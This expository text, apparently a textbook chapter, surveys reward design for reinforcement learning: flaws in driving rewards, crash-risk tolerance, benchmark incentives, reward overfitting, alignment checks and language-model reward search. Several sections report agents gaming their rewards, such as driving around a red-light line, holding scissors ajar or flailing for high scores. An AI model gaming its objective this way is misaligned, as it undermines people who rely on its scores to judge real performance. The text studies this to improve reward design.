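Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for such errors in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the papers in detail, often writing to the researchers for missing information. They also devised eight checks, most of which a designer can do on paper before training anything. A reward that fails any of the first four, which look for unsafe shaping, wrong preferences, wrong risk tolerance and learnable loopholes, has a problem, while failing one of the others is a warning.

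The check for unsafe shaping looks for terms that reward a way of driving instead of a result. Designers can use such terms safely if they keep them separate from the true reward and either use a method with a guarantee, such as potential-based shaping, or argue convincingly that their shaping is safe. Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly used shaping and two more arguably did. Their rewards encouraged cars to stay near the lane centre, overtake or keep the steering wheel straight, and one penalised changing lanes. These are reasonable habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 papers closely, and none described a separate true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

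Real costs can conflict with safety too. A penalty for fuel use, for example, discourages a car from accelerating out of danger. Knox and colleagues argue that if the designer has weighted fuel and crashes correctly, any trade between them that raises the reward also makes the trip better overall. A trade between lane centring and crashes can raise the reward while making the trip worse, because nobody wanted lane centring for its own sake.

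The preference check compares two trips, where people would agree on which is better. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Knox and colleagues could score nine of the ten rewards, because the tenth came from a simulator in which collisions appeared to be impossible. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher score than staying parked. The table shows five of these seven, followed by the two rewards that passed.

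| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Finish safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CARLA reward, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Learning from people and rewards, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Driving through a roundabout, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Target speed and path, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| High-level manoeuvres, 2020 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Crossing an intersection, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
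| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | about −2,340 | −120 | −31 |

These totals ignore discounting and depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but most of the gaps are too large for modest changes in these assumptions to reverse. One of the seven failing rewards, not shown in the table, was for a racing video game, where crashing is less serious.

A reward can fail this check and still train a good driver, because finishing safely earns the most in every row. The flaw matters when the car is unlikely to finish safely. In heavy snow, a person may decide to stay at home, but most of these rewards give a car more for setting out and crashing halfway than for staying parked.

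To check for learnable loopholes, the designer watches a trained agent for bad habits, then estimates the return with and without each habit. If the return is higher with the habit, the reward probably has a loophole. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already tuned the rewards to remove them. They found a mild one in the racing game, where the car stayed in the middle of the track instead of taking the fastest line because the reward was higher there.

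The four warning checks cover how the designer chose and described the reward:

- **Missing attributes.** If a reward covers progress but not comfort, the agent has no reason to avoid throwing passengers around.
- **Redundant attributes.** Separate penalties for collisions and repair bills both count damage to the car, which makes their combined effect harder to judge.
- **Trial-and-error design.** All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward until the agent behaved well. This can fit the reward to one algorithm and one length of training, a problem that researchers have since studied in experiments.
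- **Incomplete description.** Only one of the ten papers fully specified the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode.

### How much crash risk a reward accepts

The risk-tolerance check measures how often a car could crash before staying parked would earn more reward. Suppose completing a 1-kilometre route earns 100, covering half of it earns 50, and staying parked earns 0. If the crash penalty is 20, a crash halfway earns 50 − 20 = 30, more than staying parked, so the reward already fails the preference check. It would pass with any penalty above 50.

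With a penalty of 150, a crash halfway earns −100. If the car finishes with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway, its expected return is

$$100p - 100(1-p),$$

which is zero when $p = 0.5$. At that point, the car completes one trip for every crash. It drives 1 kilometre on the successful trip and half a kilometre before the crash, so it crashes once per 1.5 kilometres. A car that crashes less often than this earns more by driving than by parking.

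For other rewards, Knox and colleagues find the value of $p$ that satisfies

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{finish}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}},$$

where each $G$ is the return for that trip. The distance per crash is then $\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right)$ times the length of the route. In the example there is a shortcut. Each kilometre earns 100, so driving breaks even when the penalty is 100 times the number of kilometres between crashes. To accept only one crash per million kilometres, the penalty would have to be 100 million.

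Knox and colleagues applied this test to the two rewards that had passed the preference check. For the car crossing an intersection, driving breaks even at one crash per 0.11 kilometres. For the car in a crowd, the successful trip is 40 metres long and the penalty for a collision is $1000(v^2 + 0.5)$, or about 2,330 at the car's average speed of 1.35 metres per second. That gives $p = 0.96$ and one crash per 1.02 kilometres. (The paper's appendix prints a crash return of −516, which omits the speed, but the final result includes it.)

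For comparison, they estimated how far a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States drives between crashes by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37 to account for drinking. The estimated distance was about 2,000 times the distance for the stricter reward, so none of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk teenager. The comparison is rough, but a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error. A car moving at walking pace through a crowd faces different risks from a teenager on ordinary roads, and the human figures count only crashes reported to the police.

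### Do realistic penalties stop the car from learning?

The main argument for small penalties is that large ones can stop an agent from improving. Suppose the crash penalty in the example is 100 million and a beginner crashes once every 10 kilometres. For each kilometre, the agent earns 100 for progress and loses 10 million on average for crashes. It correctly learns not to drive, so it never gets the practice it needs.

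Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive fairly well, or adding shaping terms that the designer keeps separate from the true reward. They also point out that a penalty just small enough to let a beginner practise is far too small for an expert. They therefore propose setting the true penalty at the level society would accept, starting training with a smaller one, and raising it as the agent improves.

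In the example, driving is worthwhile for an agent that crashes every 10 kilometres if the crash penalty is below 1,000. Once the agent crashes only every 1,000 kilometres, the penalty can rise to almost 100,000. When the penalty reaches its true value, the temporary shaping ends and the best policy is the one that is best under the true reward.

Knox and colleagues proposed this schedule but did not test it. The last stage also requires an enormous amount of driving, because an agent that crashes once per million kilometres must drive about that far for each example of a crash.

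Designers still have to decide how large the penalty should be. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that designers can add the terms without inventing weights. Some of the figures already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020. Progress is harder to price. Suppose one car always stops halfway, while another cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both cover half the distance on average, so both earn the same reward if it is proportional to progress, but most passengers would prefer the second.

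### Training with many different weights

Designers can also train one policy for a range of reward weights. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, built Gigaflow, a simulator in which up to 150 road users share a map and one neural network controls them all. The simulated road users covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The reward has nine terms, and each agent draws most of its reward weights at random at the start of an episode.

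The network receives the reward weights of the agent it is controlling, but not those of the others, so it has to learn many driving styles and how to cope with drivers whose styles it doesn't know. Some agents drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Engineers can later change the driving style by entering different weights, without retraining. Someone still has to choose the weights, but can do so after seeing how the policy drives under each setting.

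With reward weights that put safety first, the agents drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for US drivers, and 24,800 kilometres per crash in a study of San Francisco drivers. However, the simulated cars drove among copies of the same policy, all set to be careful, and did not have to interpret camera images. The comparison therefore shows that the policy is consistent in simulation, but does not establish that it is safer than a person on a real road.

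Because future rewards are discounted, a long wait at a red light lowers the value of every later reward. The team therefore limited red lights to ten seconds in training, so that agents with a strong penalty for crossing the stop line would never gain by running one. The policy still waited at the much longer red lights in other simulators. The team also switched off a small penalty for elapsed time whenever a car was stationary.

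Sisask and colleagues used the same approach with smaller networks and tested whether the random weights changed behaviour. Agents with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs of cars would include such an agent. The other driver's weight made little difference, perhaps because a careful driver has limited ability to avoid a careless one. Cars with a very low weight for the road edge hit it more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 had no visible effect.

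Random weights did not fix flaws that every setting shared. In the simulator, a red light was a coloured line across the lane entering the intersection. The policy learned to avoid the penalty by pulling into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line. If the program measures the car's direction relative to the oncoming lane, the penalty for driving there is at most 0.25 per second. A two-second detour would then add a penalty of at most 0.5, half the maximum for running the light.

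Sisask and colleagues found this by testing the policy in CARLA and inspecting 110 red-light violations by hand. About 16% were detours of this kind. The rest occurred because CARLA's definition of a violation also covered cars that had crossed the line legally but had not fully entered the intersection when the light changed. Counting violations alone would not have separated these cases from the detours. Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for driving through the intersection while the light is red. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' policy rarely ran red lights, although its reward seems to have been very similar, and Sisask and colleagues could not explain the difference.

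Other problems came from attributes missing from the reward. It had no term for yielding at stop lines, and the map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs. In 63 test scenes where a side road met a main road, the cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who yielded in only one scene, so the cars were apparently ignoring the lines. The policy also stopped for only 39% of pedestrians waiting at crosswalks. A penalty for passing a waiting pedestrian would be easy to write, but a term for yielding would be harder because Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way for a program to determine whether a car yielded.

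Cars that train only with copies of themselves can also settle on habits that work with each other but confuse people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) call these "effective but alien driving conventions" and add a small amount of human driving data to the training. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a model of human driving as an extra reward signal. Both approaches can supply norms that nobody has managed to write as a formula, though a car rewarded for resembling human drivers may also copy their faults.

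Some developers add a separate safety layer. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, trains its system with self-play. The system generates several possible paths, and a layer called Guardrails screens them for collisions before the truck follows one. If that layer works, a flaw in the reward is less likely to cause a crash, but the layer might not catch a failure to yield.

### The case for fewer terms

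Jaeger and colleagues argue that designers should remove most of the trade-offs instead of learning all of them. Their reward at each step is

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T,$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route the car completed during the step, each $p_t$ is a factor between 0 and 1 for a minor fault, and $T$ is a penalty that applies only when the episode ends. For example, driving 4 kilometres per hour over the speed limit halves the reward for that stretch of road. Collisions, running a red light and leaving the road end the episode. $T$ is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for everything else.

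A route has only 100 points, and the car can earn each one once. It earns them only by making progress, so it cannot collect reward by waiting at a light. The reward doesn't use a target speed from a hand-written driver, but it does include a shaping factor that falls from 1 at the lane centre to 0 at the lane marking. Without this factor, the car ignored lanes.

Jaeger and colleagues compared this reward with Roach's at two batch sizes. Batch size is the amount of experience the learning algorithm uses for each update. The figures are driving scores, calculated by multiplying the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every violation.

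| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's shaped reward | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion with penalties | 21 | 38 |

With the larger batch, the agents trained on Roach's reward got stuck not driving on many routes, because a stationary car earned full marks for position and direction. Random variation between updates may have helped them escape this at the smaller batch size. At the best batch size for each reward, the results are 38 and 34, a small difference given the variation between runs. The simpler reward's main advantage is that it works with large batches, which make it practical to train on much more data.

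With 30 times as much experience, the score rose to 64, compared with 22 for Roach with its original settings. A hand-written planner scored higher, at 73, but it had advance information about the test situations.

The simpler reward also fails the preference check, because a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 and a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty $T$ small so that a beginner would not lose reward by starting to drive. The main deterrent to crashing is therefore the loss of points for the rest of the route, which shrinks as the car gets closer to its destination. A crash at the start forfeits all 100 points, while one after 99% of the route loses only 2, including the penalty. The reward therefore gives a car near its destination little incentive to drive carefully.

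Jaeger and colleagues met a version of this problem in nuPlan, where every simulation lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. After finishing, the car had no more reward to lose, so the agents drove aggressively to make quick progress. They therefore gave 60 of the 100 points for surviving and 40 for the route. Staying still earns 60 and crashing halfway earns about 50, so this reward passes the preference check. It is still far from strict, because driving earns more than standing still even for a car that finishes just over one trip in five and crashes halfway through the rest.

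### Training on the benchmark score

The nuPlan benchmark combines several measures into one score:

$$\text{score} = \text{product of multipliers} \times \text{weighted average}.$$

The multipliers cover at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and failing to make progress. The average covers route completion, time to collision (whether the car is about to hit something at current speeds), speed limits and comfort, with weights of 5, 5, 4 and 2.

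Jaeger and colleagues trained a second version of their agent on a reward that adds these four measures in the same proportions. A stationary car gets full marks on the last three, which make up 11/16 of the total weight. The benchmark's progress multiplier prevents a stationary car from scoring well. In training, the flaw caused little trouble because each nuPlan simulation starts with the car moving at the human driver's recorded speed. In CARLA, the same kind of reward led to worse driving because agents got stuck standing still.

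In nuPlan, this agent's score rose from 91.3 to 93.9 in traffic replayed from recordings. It had also trained on twice as much data, so the new reward may not account for the whole gain. The gain came from smoother driving (comfort rose from 89.1 to 97.1) and from getting further along the route (completion rose from 94.4 to 96.1). The score for avoiding at-fault collisions slipped from 97.4 to 97.2, so there is no sign that the agent crashed less.

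The result was also slightly above the 93.5 scored by replaying the human driver's route. But that replay used a simple controller that followed the route imperfectly, and a more accurate controller raised the human score to 96.2. The human also lost points for speeding, so a planner can gain points by obeying speed limits that people slightly exceed.

Driving benchmarks differ in how they penalize the same mistake. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that CARLA penalizes running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another car. nuPlan has no penalty for it, but braking hard loses comfort points and waiting delays progress, so running the light can raise the score. They describe this as an incentive and do not report a planner that learned to exploit it. However, Jaeger and colleagues dropped their penalties for running red lights and stop signs when they trained an agent for nuPlan,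 partly because the nuPlan score doesn't include these violations and partly because the recordings often label the lights wrongly.

Waymax scores can also be misleading because the route information that a planner needs is not public, so several teams gave their planners the path that the human driver took. Jaeger and colleagues warn that this can reveal which lane to choose, or even the exact path to follow. A planner can then score well without having learned to make those decisions.

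## Tuning rewards by trial and error, by hand and with language models

Most designers write a reward, train a policy on it, watch what the policy does, then change a weight or a term and train again. Researchers jokingly call this "graduate student descent", according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026). In a survey of 24 experts, reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92% had designed their latest reward this way. So had all eight self-driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues. Language models can now write and revise the reward code, so the process needs much less human work, but it still improves only what someone checks when watching the policy.

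### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Booth and colleagues studied the loop with a small grid game called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then has to go back to the water. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the true objective is for the agent to be free of hunger for as many of them as possible.

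A reward in this game is a list of four numbers, one for each condition the agent can be in: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. The plain task reward is [0, 0, 1, 1]. A designer might shape it by adding a small bonus for being only hungry, because the agent has to drink before it can eat.

Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning. They ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent without hunger during training, then changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked them again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates, so a reward's rank under one setting barely predicted its rank under another.

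Each of these averages came from only ten training runs, so some of the disagreement is noise. But the researchers repeated the most extreme cases 1,000 times. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] and a discount factor of 0.8, agents spent about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps without hunger. With a discount factor of 0.99, they spent about 13,000.

Switching algorithms had similar effects. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], the agent spent about 139,000 of a million steps without hunger using DDQN and about 15,000 using A2C. Both are standard deep learning methods that can learn this game.

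Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. It can spoil comparisons between algorithms. If a team tunes a reward using its own algorithm and then tests a rival algorithm on the same reward, the rival may lose only because the reward wasn't tuned for it. They recommend writing one reward to define the task and a second, adjustable one to help a particular algorithm learn.

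### How experts came to reward the wrong task

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same game. They called the participants experts, although the group ranged from a postdoctoral researcher to seven advanced undergraduates. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain task reward, but 97% of participants shaped it.

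To test whether a reward described the task correctly, the researchers computed its best policy directly, without learning, and checked whether that policy avoided hunger as well as the best policy for the plain reward did. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the participants' rewards passed, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, followed by being only hungry, only thirsty, and both, and set the rewards to 1, 0.3, −0.35 and −1 respectively. The best policy under these rewards was to stand at the water and drink forever. If the food is nine steps from the water and the agent gets thirsty ten steps after its last drink, the walk to the food earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, one step of eating earns 1, and the walk back, hungry and thirsty, earns −9. The round trip totals −5.3 over 19 steps, while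 drinking for 19 steps earns 5.7.

Most participants (83%) thought about rewards this way, ranking how good each condition was. Only 30% mentioned that the agent adds up rewards over time, so a mildly good condition it can stay in may be worth more than a very good one it has to travel to. The robot arm that kept holding its brick instead of stacking it had a reward with the same flaw.

Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted by the study's definition, meaning they had tried and dropped a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. With DDQN, one person's discarded reward gave 138,000 steps without hunger, compared with 1,000 for the submitted one. The definition is broad, since a person could also meet it by simply picking badly. The invalid rewards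 are stronger evidence of a problem, because even a perfect learning algorithm would learn the wrong behavior from them.

### Checking a reward against a person's ranking

Training a policy is a slow way to find such mistakes. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a check that needs no training, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories from best to worst, a program ranks the same trajectories by their return under the reward, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

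$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, $Q$ is the number in opposite orders, $X$ is the number tied only under the reward, and $Y$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is a version of Kendall's tau, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

The items can also be gambles between trajectories, which makes it possible to check attitudes to risk. Muslimani and colleagues give a driving example with four items.

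| Outcome | Return | Rank by return | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% chance of a safe trip, 10% chance of a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four items make six pairs. The two rankings order five pairs the same way and differ only on the gamble versus staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A designer could fix this by changing the return for a crash to −100. The gamble would then be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and the coefficient would rise to 1.

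A perfect score shows only that the reward agrees with the comparisons in the set. With the new penalty, a gamble with a 1% chance of crashing is worth 8.9, which is still more than parking. Few people would accept a car that crashes once in a hundred trips, but the ranking didn't include that gamble. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including trajectories that differ widely in behaviour. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 well-chosen trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

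Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if the task never ends and the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. Shaping then shifts both expected returns by the same constant, as in the proof of policy invariance. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient either.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. When they saw only the rewards, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. When they also saw the coefficient, they picked the better reward 93% of the time. The "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the game's true objective, so it had none of the mistakes or inconsistencies of a person's ranking.

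In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners had a harder job: tuning eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. All of them could see 15 pairs of video clips, which clip in each pair an expert preferred, and the return their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards from these six touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The six also reported a 30% lower mental workload.

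The difference in landings was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. The group without the coefficient had a mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20, which is consistent with one reward that always worked and four that never did. The coefficient also saved little work: people who saw it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. Muslimani, Du and colleagues therefore also developed a smooth version of the coefficient that lets a program learn the reward from people's preferences.

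### Measuring the distance between two rewards

EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares one reward function with another instead of with a person's ranking. A program takes a sample of transitions, meaning single steps from one state to the next, and computes both rewards for each. It first converts the rewards to a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping, then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between them. The distance is

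$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 between equivalent rewards, about 0.71 between unrelated ones and 1 between exact opposites. A correlation of 0.92 gives a distance of 0.2.

EPIC requires no human judgments, but it does require a reference reward that the designer already trusts. It is therefore useful for checking whether a shaped reward has drifted from an existing one. A new task usually has no such reference, so the designer has to collect human judgments, as with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. The results of both methods depend on the sample. If the sampled transitions come only from competent driving, for example, EPIC cannot detect that two rewards score driving on the pavement differently.

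### Language models that write the reward code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the whole loop for simulated robots. Their program works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the robot's state and actions. It writes 16 reward functions in Python, each with separately named terms.
2. The program trains a policy on each reward that runs without errors.
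3. It scores every policy with the benchmark's own measure of the task, such as the success rate, and keeps the best reward.
4. It gives GPT-4 that reward with a summary of training, which lists the value of each term and the task score at several points.
5. GPT-4 writes 16 revised rewards, and the loop repeats.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds, so one task can require up to 400 policies. In one example, a robot hand had to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4 changed a constant in the rotation term, put the distance between fingertips and object into an exponential that stays between 0 and 1, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

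The summary in the fourth step helps because a low success rate alone doesn't show which term to change. A term whose value stays flat throughout training, for instance, is probably not guiding the policy. When the researchers reported only the task score instead of the summary, average performance on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

Eureka's rewards beat the benchmarks' expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks, even though Ma and colleagues used training settings tuned for the human rewards. However, the human rewards were fixed, while Eureka could try hundreds of candidates and choose among them with the same measure that decided the final comparison. The experiment shows that a large automated search beats the rewards experts had published, but not how the experts would have done with the same number of attempts.

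When Eureka's search started from a human-written reward, it did better than either that reward or Eureka alone on every task tested, even where the human reward was poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at identifying which quantities matter but worse at turning them into a formula.

Later systems change one or more steps of the loop. CARD saves training time by first checking that a new reward ranks stored successful trajectories above failed ones. REvolve keeps several groups of rewards instead of a single winner, and people choose between videos of the resulting behaviour. DrEureka prompts the language model to reward stable, smooth motion and to choose how much to vary the simulator's physics, so that the policy is more likely to work on a real robot. The Reward Design Agent of Lee and colleagues splits an instruction into subtasks and has a vision-language model check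 images of the robot for each one.

### Writing a racing reward without a success measure

Eureka needs a program to score the finished policy, which is hard to write for a goal like good sportsmanship. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to work without such a program. They gave a language model a list of the game's variables and the one-line task "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

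In each round the model writes ten rewards. A filter based on the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient keeps the five that agree best with earlier preferences, and the system trains an agent on each. A vision-language model then compares every pair of agents, using video and recorded data such as the car's movements. A person reviews the agent that does best in these comparisons and writes comments for the next round. After four rounds, the researchers train a final agent on the chosen reward for five times as long.

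They compared the full system with two simpler versions, running each ten times. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the course than the worst of five Gran Turismo Sophy agents did.

| System | Valid agents | Average finishing place better than Sophy's |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents per round, with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One agent per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
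| Five agents per round, with a language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The system always produced a valid agent when a person commented on one agent per round, and usually failed without those comments. However, these races were against the game's built-in drivers, and contact time is only a rough measure of sportsmanship because it ignores who was to blame. Sophy's designers had discovered its aggressive driving in a race against skilled people, and the new agents were not tested in such a race.

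The vision-language model agreed with human experts on 74% of pairs, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (79%). With video alone, its agreement fell to 63%. The filter probably contributed little. In a later analysis, it needed about 100 stored preferences to predict which agents would win comparisons clearly better than chance, but each search had collected at most 40.

The generated rewards were also much alike. When the researchers adjusted the weights of other rewards to match one of the best, their correlation with it was almost 1. The language model had mostly used the same terms each time, and good rewards differed from bad ones largely in the weights.

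### Which parts of the loop help

Papers on these systems use different simulators, language models and training budgets, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD (Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design), which puts the systems in one framework. The researchers compared six methods on up to 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Five methods trained 40 policies per search, and CARD, which writes one reward per round, trained four.

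REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and the Reward Design Agent did best on the fourth. Otherwise no method consistently beat another. CARD used about a tenth of the training and scored lower, but the gap in scores was smaller than the researchers expected from the difference in computation.

They also switched 30 design choices on one at a time, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

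- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last version;
- giving the language model a summary of the results;
- ranking rewards by task success;
- showing the model the last four turns of the search.

The simulator's source code, tips on reward engineering and several more elaborate search methods did not clearly help. With 30 separate tests, one of the four could have passed by luck. The researchers then started from the Reward Design Agent and tried 24 combinations of simple choices. The two resulting methods ranked first and second overall.

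BIRD also used the EPIC distance to check whether repeated revision brings generated rewards closer to the benchmark's own reward. On ten tabletop tasks, three methods produced rewards at a distance of about 0.2 and a fourth at about 0.3, and the distance grew slightly over five rounds. Rewards closer to the benchmark's did not train better policies (the correlation was −0.08 on these tasks and 0.08 on simpler locomotion and control tasks). Evidently a different reward can train a policy just as well, so distance from a reference reward predicts performance poorly.

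### High scores for strange behaviour

To check whether higher scores meant better behaviour, two of the BIRD researchers rated 257 clips of trained policies on five-point scales. They rated how fully each policy completed the task and, for most clips, how natural it looked. They knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip.

On HumanoidBench, a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward. The robots flailed their way forward, and raters judged all nine policies unnatural.

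Reinforcement learning often finds odd solutions, so the training might have been at fault rather than the reward. To rule this out, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. In one the humanoid hopped while facing backwards, and in the other it rocked in place. Both earned about as much of the reference reward as the learned policies. The walking reward combines scores for standing upright, moving at about 1 metre per second and using little effort. The crawling reward uses the same speed and effort scores, plus scores for keeping the body low and staying in a tunnel. Many movements that no one would call walking or crawling can score well on these terms. Most of the methods selected rewards by this reference score during the search, so the search did not screen out such movements.

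In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. One policy at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It still scored well on the reference reward, even though that reward included terms for contact force. It scored poorly on the benchmark's separate reward for human preferences.

The study also measured how well people judge success from video. The table gives the rank correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark scores.

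| Tasks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Meta-World (tabletop tasks such as opening a drawer) | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple locomotion and control) | 0.57 |
| Assistax (helping a patient) | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 |

A viewer can easily see whether a drawer is open, but not how hard a tool is pressing on an arm. In the patient tasks, people rated completion at 0.45 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, while the benchmark score was 0.24, because the arm often looked well placed when the tool wasn't touching its target. On HumanoidBench, people's ratings were lower than the benchmark score, at 0.10 compared with 0.33. A low correlation can therefore come from errors in either the human ratings or the benchmark scores.

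The two raters agreed well on completion (a correlation of 0.83) and less well on naturalness (0.54). For poor policies, a vision-language model was about as close to the benchmark scores as people were. For high-scoring ones, its average error was about 0.42, against about 0.23 for people. A search that relies on such a model therefore gets less reliable scores as its policies improve. Some camera angles hid the outcome, but the model scored those clips anyway. The researchers noticed this only when they watched the clips themselves.

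### How often generated rewards fail

In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted failures among the rewards that two automated systems, Eureka and URDP, generated for 20 tasks with a pair of simulated hands. Both have a language model write the reward terms, but URDP uses a separate statistical method to tune them.

| System | High reward but failed task | No useful learning |
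|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 10.4% | 21.2% |
| URDP | 4.7% | 12.6% |

Rewards written by a language model can lead to reward hacking, also called specification gaming. In one task, robot hands had to open a pair of scissors, and the language model added a reward for the scissors being open. The agent held them slightly open and collected the reward at every step. In another task, lifting a pot, a reward for the pot's upward speed was so noisy that the agent never learned to lift it.

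Yang and colleagues tried to remove unhelpful reward terms before any training on the new task. They trained policies on 14 tasks with many different weights, estimated which terms affected success, and gave the language model a graph of the results and told it to set the other terms to zero. On six new tasks, its first batch of rewards reached an average success rate of 0.85, about as good as URDP after several rounds. When the language model had to guess the graph without this data, the average was 0.09.

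The failure rates cover all the rewards a system generated, most of which the search would discard. A policy that holds scissors slightly open has a low success rate, so Eureka would normally choose a different reward. Automated search can therefore produce good results even when many of the generated rewards are unreliable. This selection fails when the success measure itself can be exploited, as on HumanoidBench, and a larger search then makes it more likely that some candidate reward will produce a policy that exploits it. The performance gains are therefore most convincing for tasks such as opening a drawer, where a simple check captures nearly everything the designer wants.

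For other tasks, a person can give feedback on qualities the score doesn't measure. Ma, Liang and colleagues had someone watch a simulated humanoid run and describe what to correct, and GPT-4 revised the reward after each comment. The final policy ran a little slower than the one from the fully automatic search but had a steadier gait. When 20 people who had not been involved compared videos of the two, a large majority preferred the slower one.

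## Rewards given by human judges and learned models

Most of the rewards described so far are code that reads exact quantities, such as the height of a brick, from a simulator. A physical robot often has no sensor that can detect whether a towel is folded or the right drawer is open. Designers can instead ask a person to judge the behaviour, or train a model to judge it from camera images. The agent then learns whatever behaviour the judge scores highly, including behaviour the judge scores highly by mistake.

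### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human judgments alone. Each agent began by acting at random. From time to time a person watched two short clips of its behaviour and picked the one closer to the goal. A network called a reward model learned to predict these choices by scoring each clip, and the agent used the scores as its reward.

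The usual way to turn two scores into a predicted choice is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}},$$

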